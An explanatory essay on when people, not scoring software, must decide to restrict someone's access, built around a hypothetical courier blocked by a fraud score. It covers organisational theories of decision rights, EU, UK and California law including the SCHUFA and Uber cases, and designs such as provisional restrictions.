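# Human decision rights over automated scores that restrict access

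## Scores, restrictions and the right to decide

A risk score is a number or grade that a computer system assigns to a person or account to rate how risky or trustworthy they are. Banks, employers, shops, public agencies and online services use such scores, and many of these organizations attach consequences to them. A person whose score passes a set limit may have to prove their identity again, wait for a payment, or lose their account. Sometimes a person decides whether to impose the consequence, and sometimes the software imposes it alone. In many other cases, a person formally makes the decision but approves whatever the software recommends.

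Automated scores restrict access in many different settings. On work platforms, a score can stop a driver or courier from taking jobs. Lenders score applicants on the risk that they won't repay and turn some down. Benefits agencies score claims for fraud or error and select some for investigation, which can delay payment. Police forces and border authorities use scores to choose whom to stop, search or question. Shops use them to refuse returns or payment options, and a legal note in the National Law Review suggests that businesses should check both uses. Online services lock accounts that look stolen or abusive. In computer security, software scores a login or device and cuts it off from the network if the score is bad enough.

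### The courier's case

A hypothetical courier delivers meals for an app that pays by the kilometre. On one delivery, the shortest route is 3.0 km, but the app records 4.4 km. The courier's fraud score rises from 71 to 83 on a scale from 0 to 100. The platform's limit is 80, so the software blocks the account within seconds, without anyone at the platform reviewing the case, and the courier gets no more orders.

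Uber temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, some of them for needless detours, according to Biçer (2026) in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. Uber is contesting the fine.

In the courier's case, 83 is the *score* and 80 is the *threshold*, the score that triggers an action. Choosing the threshold is separate from choosing the action, but the two are easy to confuse because the courier's app combines them. Crossing 80 could produce only a *flag*, which marks the case for someone to look at. Here it also produces a *restriction*, meaning any loss or limit of access. The platform could instead flag at 80 and block at 95, or flag at 80 and block only if a person approves.

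If roadworks had closed a bridge and the courier had detoured over the next one, the flag would be a *wrong flag*, known in statistics as a false positive, because the courier did not commit the suspected fraud. The 4.4 km would still be correct, since the courier did take a longer route than the shortest one. The mistake would be to infer fraud from the detour.

Restrictions run from trifling to ruinous. For the courier, in rough order of severity, they would be:

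- an extra check, such as a photograph of the courier's face before the next order;
- limited function, where the courier keeps delivering but the app holds back the disputed pay;
- suspension, which stops all orders for a time;
- exclusion, which closes the account for good.

The order is only rough. An extra check takes a minute, but if the phone's camera is broken, it works as a suspension. Holding back a week's pay can hurt more than a day without orders. A suspension with no end date is in effect an exclusion. A *provisional restriction* avoids that last problem because it lapses unless a human confirms it within a set time.

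### From record to judgement

Where in all this could a person come in? An older engineering scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, ranked systems on a single line of ten levels of automation, which suggests that any gain in automation costs some human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, broke the work into four stages instead, so that a designer can ask of each one whether to automate it and how far. In the courier's case the stages look like this:

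1. Gathering information: the phone logs positions and times.
2. Analysing it: software fits the positions to a map, gets 4.4 km, compares that with 3.0 km, and combines the difference with the courier's history to give 83.
3. Choosing an action: a rule selects a block for any score above 80.
4. Carrying it out: the account stops receiving orders.

The courier's app fully automates every stage, but a platform could automate only some of them. Software could do the logging and arithmetic, which people would do slowly and badly, while a person decides how to act on the result. Automating more of the information gathering does not reduce human control over the choice of action, and it may even help by giving the person better information.

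The case passes from record to judgement in the middle of the analysis. Anyone with the log and a map can check that the courier rode 4.4 km. That this is 1.4 km more than the shortest route is still a sum, though it already depends on a yardstick, since the shortest route on the map may not be the shortest on the roads open that evening. The 83 is something else. It expresses a suspicion about honesty, and no log of positions contains honesty. (The log of what a system observed, with time and source, before anyone interprets it, is the *incident record*.)

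This affects where in the process the person belongs. If the platform hires someone to choose the action and gives them the score, it can truthfully say that a human decides whether to block. But the score already includes the doubtful inference from a detour to fraud, and the person receives only the result.

The four stages are a decent way to classify a task, but they are poor at predicting what a person will do at the stage a designer has assigned them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate automated systems, agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems, because the outcome probably depends on more than how humans process information.

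Writers on AI policy use a looser vocabulary for the same problem. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish a human in the loop, who actively takes part in the system's decisions, from a human on the loop, who supervises and intervenes when something seems wrong, and a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system's objectives. They recommend the on-the-loop arrangement for low-risk systems, such as financial fraud detection, since this supervision doesn't slow operations down. The courier's app also detects fraud, but losing an evening's income or a livelihood isn't obviously a low risk, so the recommendation suits detecting fraud much better than blocking the courier. Classifying systems by their purpose hides this difference, so a risk assessment has to consider what restriction follows.

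### Who proposes and who approves

A map of stages does not show who may decide. *Decision rights* are the recognised power to impose a restriction, keep it or lift it. The *reviewer* is the person who exercises this power over a flagged case, and an *override* is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the score's recommendation.

The standard way of dividing decision rights comes from the economics of the firm. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain how organisations survive when the people who make the decisions don't bear most of the gains and losses. A manager spending other people's money has less reason to be careful with it. They cut a decision into four steps:

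- initiation, in which someone makes a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, in which someone carries them out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how well the deciders performed and rewards them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and these two steps together are called "decision management". Ratifying and monitoring the decision are called "decision control". Fama and Jensen hypothesise that when the people who decide don't bear the main consequences, the organisations that survive separate management from control, so that no one has exclusive charge of both for the same decision.

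In the courier's app, the same software proposes a block through the score, approves it automatically through the threshold rule, and carries it out. If nobody at the platform counts how many blocks turn out to be wrong, there is also no monitoring. Monitoring here means watching the deciders, so tracking the couriers more closely would not count.

The platform might reply that a person approved this block months earlier by setting the threshold at 80. A rule does approve many cases at once, and that may be enough for an extra identity check. But whoever set the threshold knew nothing about the closed bridge. Fama and Jensen put great weight on "specific information", which is detail that is hard to pass from one person to another, and they expect complex organisations to delegate decisions to the people who hold it. Here the courier holds it but has no part in any of the four steps.

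They don't think it is always worth separating the roles of proposing, approving and carrying out a decision. In a small business, one person who has the relevant knowledge and bears the losses can sensibly do all three. A café owner who bars a regular customer loses that customer's money, but when the platform blocks a courier on a Friday evening, another courier makes the deliveries.

That difference also shows the limit of the theory. Fama and Jensen's controls protect people with a right to the organisation's leftover income, especially shareholders. The analysis covers only private organisations that rest on voluntary contracts, so it does not apply to a benefits agency. Competition, as they describe it, would push a platform to control decisions that cost its owners money, but a wrongly blocked courier may cost them almost nothing. The four steps are therefore a good guide to how a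 platform could divide the work, but they give little reason to expect it to do so for the courier's sake.

### Formal and real authority

Even if the platform separates the score from the block and puts a reviewer between them with the right to refuse the block, the reviewer may not actually control anything.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one, and a superior may overrule the recommendation. The superior can spend time and effort investigating the projects herself. If she succeeds in learning about them, she picks the one she likes best, and her formal authority is real. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, because choosing blindly among the other projects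 would probably turn out worse, and the subordinate has real authority without the formal right to decide.

How hard will she look? Write E for the probability that she informs herself, g(E) for what that costs her, e for the probability that the subordinate is informed, and B for her gain from her own favourite project. Write α for the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. Her expected payoff is

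EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

and it is highest where the benefit of a little more looking equals its cost:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left-hand side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or closer to her in aims. With e at 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the value of looking from 0.55B to 0.19B, about a third of what it was. The same applies when a score takes the subordinate's place. The better the score usually is, the less reason even a diligent person has to check it, including on the evening when the bridge is closed.

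The problem gets worse as the number of cases grows. When the superior has m subordinates, the burden on her depends on her total effort, and the condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). If g′ rises in proportion to total effort and e stays fixed (a reasonable assumption for software, whose performance doesn't improve when it is supervised less), then having ten times as many cases cuts the chance that each is properly examined to a tenth. Aghion and Tirole list both overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates.

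A reviewer who can see only the score can't become informed however hard they try, so E is zero. Approving everything yields eαB, which is better than doing nothing as long as the score is better than useless. Urging this reviewer to be more critical is pointless, because they have no other evidence to check the score against. The failure therefore differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence against it. The National Law Review's note asks whether the person reviewing has "sufficient information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation". The platform can grant the authority with one line in a job description, but to be informed the reviewer also needs the route log, the road closures and the courier's own account.

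In the model, a reviewer who knows nothing about a case approves the suspension because approval has a positive expected payoff, while doing nothing has a payoff of zero. This result depends on how the platform counts mistakes. If the platform counted the full harm of a wrongful suspension against each approval, the expected payoff of blind approval could fall below zero, and the reviewer's best response to an empty file would then be to lift the block.

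The comparison between a score and a subordinate is imperfect in one respect, because a score, unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, has no preferences. But the people who tune the score have targets. A fraud team held responsible for money lost will favour a threshold that catches more fraud even if it also produces more wrong flags. In that case, α measures how well the team's target fits with whatever the reviewer is supposed to protect.

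The timing of the review also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior may stop the project afterwards, but loses something by doing so. She then overrules only when she would lose more by leaving the project alone, so smaller mistakes stand. A platform that blocks first and reviews later has set up the same arrangement. If lifting a block takes the reviewer half an hour and a written justification, while leaving it takes one click, many wrongful blocks will stay in place because they seem minor to the reviewer, though they may not be minor to the courier. A provisional restriction reverses this, because the block ends by itself unless someone makes the effort to keep it.

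## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

European law on whether a platform may block a courier without a human decision goes back to France's data protection act of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred public bodies and private companies from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile, and barred judges from basing a ruling on such a profile at all. The European Union adopted the weaker rule, against sole reliance on a profile, in a 1995 directive and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018.

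The word "sole" left a loophole. To keep the speed of automation, an organisation can put an employee between the score and the restriction, give that employee no information to review, and argue that the decision no longer rests solely on a machine. Much of the later law is meant to close this loophole. Some rules depend on what the employee actually contributes, and others drop the word "solely".

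### The questions in Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It applies only if there is a decision about a person, the decision is *solely automated* (made without meaningful human involvement), and its effects are serious enough.

If the answer is yes each time, the organisation needs one of three exceptions:

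- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, but a company's own fraud policy does not count as such a law.

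Lawyers long disagreed about whether people had to invoke this right before it protected them. The EU's highest court has since treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as the lawyer Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The courier therefore does not have to object in advance, and the platform has to show that an exception applies.

Article 22 does not define how much human involvement is enough. Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the score does not meet this last condition, however senior they are.

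The three questions are easy to answer for the courier. The app decides to block the account, nobody takes part, and the courier's income stops. The platform's best argument would be that the contract exception applies because it cannot run a delivery service without stopping fraud immediately. Under the same guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, and the exception fails if a less intrusive method would also work. The platform could have a person check the route log and road closures before blocking the account, or it could withhold only the disputed pay for that delivery. The argument would be stronger for blocking an account that a thief was emptying.

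### When the score is already the decision

Many organisations buy their scores. The seller can then claim that it only supplies information, and the buyer can claim that its own staff decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in its first ruling on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by looking at how others who share certain characteristics with them behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data and asked it to delete some entries that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its methods, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners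 made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a score counts as automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored (operative part reproduced by Michalsons, a South African law firm). In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Genicot identifies two arguments behind the ruling.

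The CJEU had two reasons for treating the score itself as the decision. First, according to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", so the bank's own decision added very little. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CJEU looked for real authority and disregarded formal authority. Second, counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic, but SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it.

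Anyone who buys or sells scores can apply the factual argument as a rough test by checking how many bad scores led to a refusal or a block. If nearly all did, a person's sign-off is weak evidence that a human made the decision, though the CJEU did not name a percentage. The test is rough because a very accurate score would produce the same pattern even with a careful reviewer.

Genicot sees a practical difficulty in the ruling because the same score would be a decision at a bank that treats it as a knock-out criterion but only information at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Yet the credit agency has to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how. He suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, however it is later used. That would give agencies certainty, but it would also extend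 the prohibition to scores that hardly influence anyone.

German courts have since disagreed about who has to prove that a score was decisive, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. Regional courts in Bamberg, Bayreuth and Leipzig sided with consumers. The Bayreuth court presumed that lenders follow the score unless SCHUFA proves otherwise, and awarded €3,000 in damages for several violations. The Leipzig court held that the abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three judgments. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich instead required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision, noting that lending law already obliges banks to consider income and assets. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), a preliminary order from the Munich court,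 likewise found no basis for a general ban on automated scoring without a concrete fault in the individual case.

The higher courts are right that the CJEU did not presume that the score plays a decisive role in every case. But their rule puts the burden of proof on rejected applicants, who cannot inspect the bank's files for evidence. An organisation can reduce the uncertainty for both sides by recording how much weight the score carried and what else its staff considered, as PayTechLaw also advises. PayTechLaw adds that the German legislature has been working on a proposed section 37a of the federal data protection act, which would provide a specific legal basis for credit scoring.

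The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's own case on narrower ground. It ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA had violated her right of access by not explaining which factors produced her score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

Regulators also applied the ruling in 2025, and the German blog datenschutz notizen describes two cases. In Austria, an energy supplier confirmed a consumer's online application and rejected it about a minute later, relying on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. It held that KSV1870 had made an automated decision that no exception justified, because the agency had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no authorising law. The authority found the supplier's own automated rejection lawful because it accepted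 that the rejection was necessary for entering into a contract, but it reprimanded the supplier for giving too little information. KSV1870 may no longer calculate scores about that consumer for automated decisions without the consumer's consent.

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 for failing to explain its automated refusals of credit card applications, not for automating the decisions. The company had sent rejected applicants boilerplate replies.

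### Uber's automatic deactivations

The biggest penalty under Article 22 so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), imposed on Uber over its automated decisions. The AP's decision was dated 17 August 2026, and it confirmed the fine publicly four days later. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts that, before ruling on the automated decisions, the AP fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

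The AP found that Uber's systems deactivated accounts in these situations:

- when they suspected fraud, temporarily;
- when customer ratings were too low, temporarily;
- when ratings stayed low, permanently.

The AP classified all of these decisions as solely automated because of what CNIL calls the "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers lost their Uber income while deactivated, which was enough for a significant effect. The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* quotes Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, as saying that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Her word "first" is relevant to any platform that blocks people immediately and offers a review afterwards.

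Uber rejects the decision. According to Uber, fraud suspensions were usually brief, it did not permanently deactivate accounts suspected of fraud without human review, and it had never automated decisions on permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). A spokesperson also said that the fraud process ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022 (Nairametrics, *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the incidents to 2018–2022 and confirms that Uber has stopped the violations.

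In these published statements, the factual dispute is mainly about permanent deactivation. Uber argues that the temporary fraud suspensions were short and that it stopped using them long ago, not that a person took part in them. Even if a court accepted all of Uber's account of the permanent deactivations, it would still have to decide whether a short suspension affects a driver significantly. The AP thinks it does, because the driver's income stops suddenly. A ten-minute suspension surely differs from a ten-day one, though, and the regulators' public summaries don't give the length of the suspensions.

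Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That count covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, and it excludes every driver suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published its own count. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, which does look absurd, but the AP set it as a fraction of Uber's turnover, not per driver. PPC Land puts that turnover at about €44.5 billion in 2025, which makes the fine about 1.85% of turnover. The legal maximum is 4%.

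The European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026 reports that Uber has appealed and that there is no final judicial decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note dated 4 November, also reports the appeal. The fine may well change, since by PPC Land's account close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines is under challenge or annulled. A platform that still suspends people without a human decision would be unwise to wait for the outcome.

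### How a person must check a machine's hit

Article 22 and the Uber decision show when a person must take part, but they give little guidance on how to handle a flag. The CJEU has been more specific about air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a special unit in each member state, where software compares them with databases and with preset criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive requires a person to review each flagged match, or "hit", individually before the unit passes it on.

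A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system, and in June 2022 the CJEU gave judgment in Case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*. It upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading, partly because of the error rate. The Court cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, according to which human review found that at least five out of every six people flagged by the automated processing had been flagged wrongly. At that rate, a reviewer who confirmed all of 600 flags would confirm at least 500 wrong ones.

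The Court required several things of the member states and their units:

- Reviewers need clear, precise and objective criteria for checking whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes in question, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination.
- The unit has to document the processing, including the human review, so that others can check its lawfulness.
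- The authorities that act on the result must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion over the software's where the two differ.
- The unit may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention.

The last requirement also partly concerns the reviewer, because the Court worried that nobody might be able to work out why such a system had produced a hit.

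The judgment interprets a directive for police work and does not bind a delivery app. It is still the Court's most concrete account of how to check a flag, and nearly all of it also fits a delivery app. In the courier's case, written criteria might require the reviewer to compare the route with that evening's road closures and check whether other couriers took the same detour. The requirement to prefer the reviewer's conclusion would rule out letting the score block the account again the next morning.

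### Work platforms: a human decision without exceptions

The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) avoids the problem of "solely" by omitting the word. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule covers both employees and the self-employed, so it would cover the courier either way.

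This rule is much stricter than Article 22 for these restrictions. It has no exception for contracts or consent, and it applies without proof that a suspension was serious. Nor does it exempt short or provisional restrictions. If software suspends an account for two hours until a reviewer arrives, the software has still made the decision to suspend it. On a plain reading, software may flag the courier and prepare the file, but a person must then impose the restriction. It is less clear whether withholding one disputed payment counts as equivalent detriment.

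The directive does not define "taken by a human being", so a platform could argue that an employee who confirms blocks all day is taking decisions. Article 10(2) makes that argument harder to sustain. It requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee and evaluate automated decisions, and those people must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. Strictly, though, these requirements apply to the overseers, and Article 10(5) does not expressly extend them to whoever decides the individual case. National laws could settle the point, and a careful platform would apply the same standard to both.

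Data protection authorities will enforce these rules where they concern personal data, with the same maximum fines as the GDPR. The directive also gives workers the right to written reasons and to a review.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, and that eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft. At the deadline, the Hungarian news site 444, citing EUobserver, added Lithuania to the list and reported that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the requirements. A directive does not normally bind a private company until national law implements it, so a courier in Berlin has to rely on Article 22 for now, while one in Milan can use the directive's stronger rule. The European Commission can take late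 states to court, where they risk fines. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are delaying in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive.

### The AI Act: the power to override

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the matter through the design of the system. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

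- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
- stop the system.

The organisation that uses the system must in turn assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

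High-risk uses include hiring, monitoring and dismissing workers, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and credit scoring. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so it may not cover a bank that freezes accounts over suspected fraud. The courier's app would more likely fall under the rules on managing workers.

Article 14 ensures that the people overseeing a system can override it, but it doesn't give anyone the right to have a person decide their case. A platform could buy a well-designed system, train its staff, and still let nearly every block take effect without review. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 goes further than the other laws by generally requiring two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

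Providers may also lack the knowledge that Article 14 presupposes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring systems that use another company's language model to parse CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. It finds that the provider of such a system may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance. The employer then struggles to oversee a system that even its provider only partly understands.

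The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, Article 14 is useful as a specification, but nobody can enforce it against a provider.

### Britain and California

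The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must inform the person, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old prohibition still applies mainly to sensitive data. Mills & Reeve explain that for other data, an organisation with these safeguards in place can now rely on its own legitimate interests, which the EU rule does not allow. They add that this change would not necessarily have made Uber's process lawful in the UK.

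A British platform may be allowed to let software block a courier, as long as a person can step in afterwards. In the EU, the platform would first need to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The UK's parallel rules for the police, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, include something close to a procedure for blocking first and reviewing later. A police force can skip the usual safeguards where it needs to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. Unlike a provisional restriction, the decision does not lapse if the reconsideration is late.

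The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, the ICO treats human involvement as meaningful only if it is active, and expects the reviewer to be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The ICO may since have issued a final version, which is worth checking before relying on the draft's wording.

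The draft also says that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, in the ICO's view, because it happens before there is any case to decide. This weighs against the platform's reply that setting the threshold counted as approval. There is an exception for software that merely applies a human's rule, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, which does not take a "decision" at all. A platform would have a weak claim that "block above 80" is such a rule, because a card's type is a plain fact, while the courier's score of 83 is itself the product of an automated evaluation.

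The ICO notes that freezing a bank account can be trivial for one person and serious for another. An organisation that cannot reliably tell these people apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. (In a separate report on recruitment, the ICO found that many employers described tools as decision support when the tools were in effect deciding.)

According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) argued in a draft definition of March 2025 that assessors need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. The second requirement is unusual, since most of the other tests can be met even if nobody ever uses that authority.

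California has the most precise wording. The regulations of the state's privacy agency apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which it does when a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person has to:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision;
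3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who sees only the score fails the second condition, and one who needs a manager's permission to lift a block probably fails the third. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work (including independent contracting) and healthcare. Failing the test is legal in itself, but the business must then notify people, explain the technology, and in general let them opt out or appeal to a human. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

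### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

EU law may come to permit more automation. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package, to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would stay much the same, but the contract exception would become easier to use because, according to PPC Land, the new text would make clear that a company may decide by automated means alone even where a human could make the decision.

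That would remove the strongest objection to blocking the courier, which is that a person could have checked the route log first. PPC Land concludes that the analysis of Uber's conduct "would have looked different" under such a text. Even if so, Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for the contract and that drivers could obtain human intervention. The Platform Work Directive's separate rule on accounts would also still apply.

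The Commission proposed the change to Article 22 on the same day as it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties. The postponement has become law, but the change to Article 22 was still a proposal when PPC Land discussed it in August 2026, and Mills & Reeve's note of 4 November still gives the original rule as the law in force. An organisation designing a process now should therefore work from the existing text.

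| Law | Which decisions | What the human must be able to do | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision (regulators' guidelines) | 25 May 2018; change proposed in November 2025 |
| EU passenger data directive, as read in C-817/19 | Action by the authorities on automated hits in air passenger records | Check each hit against objective criteria; the reviewer's conclusion takes precedence | Directive of 2016; judgment of June 2022 |
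| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract, and decisions of equivalent detriment | Take the decision; overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override | National laws due by 2 December 2026; four states met the deadline |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of high-risk AI, including hiring, managing workers, public benefits and credit scoring | Understand the system, watch for automation bias, override the output, stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
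| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Take an active part, with training to understand the system (ICO draft); intervene on request | 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making | Significant decisions on lending, housing, education, work and healthcare | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, change the decision | 1 January 2026; existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

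## Deciding which restrictions need a human decision

Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to suspend a courier in Milan. Elsewhere, the law often lets whoever sets up the system choose when to involve a person. A British bank may let software freeze an account as long as the customer can have a person reconsider, and the GDPR doesn't require a human decision for a restriction with no significant effect. An instruction to keep a human in the loop doesn't settle the choice, because it doesn't specify at what stage a person should be involved.

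### Five arrangements

Software and people can share the decision in five ways. For the courier with a score of 83, they would look like this:

1. The machine restricts. The software suspends the account, and a person looks at the case only if the courier complains.
2. The machine asks for more proof. The app demands a photograph of the courier's face, and the courier carries on working once it matches.
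3. The machine restricts provisionally. The software suspends the account, but the suspension ends after two hours unless a reviewer has confirmed it.
4. The machine recommends and a human decides first. The software flags the case, and the courier keeps working until a reviewer has looked at it.
5. A human decides without the score. The reviewer gets the route log, the map and the courier's explanation, and never learns about the 83.

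Asking for more proof works only if honest people can supply it and dishonest people can't. A photograph shows who is riding the bike, which is useful if the platform suspects that someone has borrowed the account, but it shows nothing about the detour.

Deciding without the score takes more than hiding the number, because if the score selects the cases, reviewers still know that it was high. To hide that, the organisation has to mix in cases that the software did not flag, or take cases from another source, such as customer complaints. A partial solution is for reviewers to write down a preliminary decision before the software shows them its suggestion. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, counts this among the more promising ways to improve decisions that people make with algorithms.

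A provisional restriction needs the most careful design, because it is easy to build one that is provisional only in name. The time limit has to start when the software blocks the account, not when a reviewer opens the file. When it expires, the software has to lift the block automatically and must not reimpose it on the same facts. A reviewer who confirms the block should have to give a reason other than the score. Otherwise, reviewers could confirm blocks just to keep them from expiring. A reviewer can still suspend the courier later, but would have to justify that as a new decision.

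The length of the window should depend on how much a wrongly blocked person can bear, and the organisation should then find enough reviewers to meet it (the arithmetic is in a later section). If the reviewers start at nine on Monday morning, a two-hour block on Friday evening will always lapse before anyone reviews it, and people who cheat will soon learn to do it then. The platform may then want to extend the window to Monday to suit the reviewers' hours, which would keep an honest courier blocked all weekend.

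A block can also lapse because no reviewer was on duty, letting a thief back in. The organisation bears this risk by design, because it can hire reviewers and the blocked person cannot. Where a lapse could be disastrous, the organisation can require more proof when the block expires instead of restoring full access.

### Grounds for choosing

The best reason to let a machine act first is that waiting can do harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review takes time, which can hinder urgent decisions. Reviewers also cost money, but that is as much a reason to restrict fewer people as to automate. The organisation should work out what it would lose in the time a reviewer needs, and whether a smaller measure would prevent that loss. While a reviewer checks the courier's detour, the platform risks only overpaying for a few more kilometres, which it could prevent by withholding the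 disputed amounts.

Severity depends on both the restriction and the person affected, as the ICO says of frozen bank accounts, so an organisation should plan for the people a restriction would hurt most.

Losing an account may have permanent consequences even if restoring it takes seconds, so it is easy to overstate how reversible a restriction is. Back pay, for example, can make up for a lost evening's work but not for an eviction.

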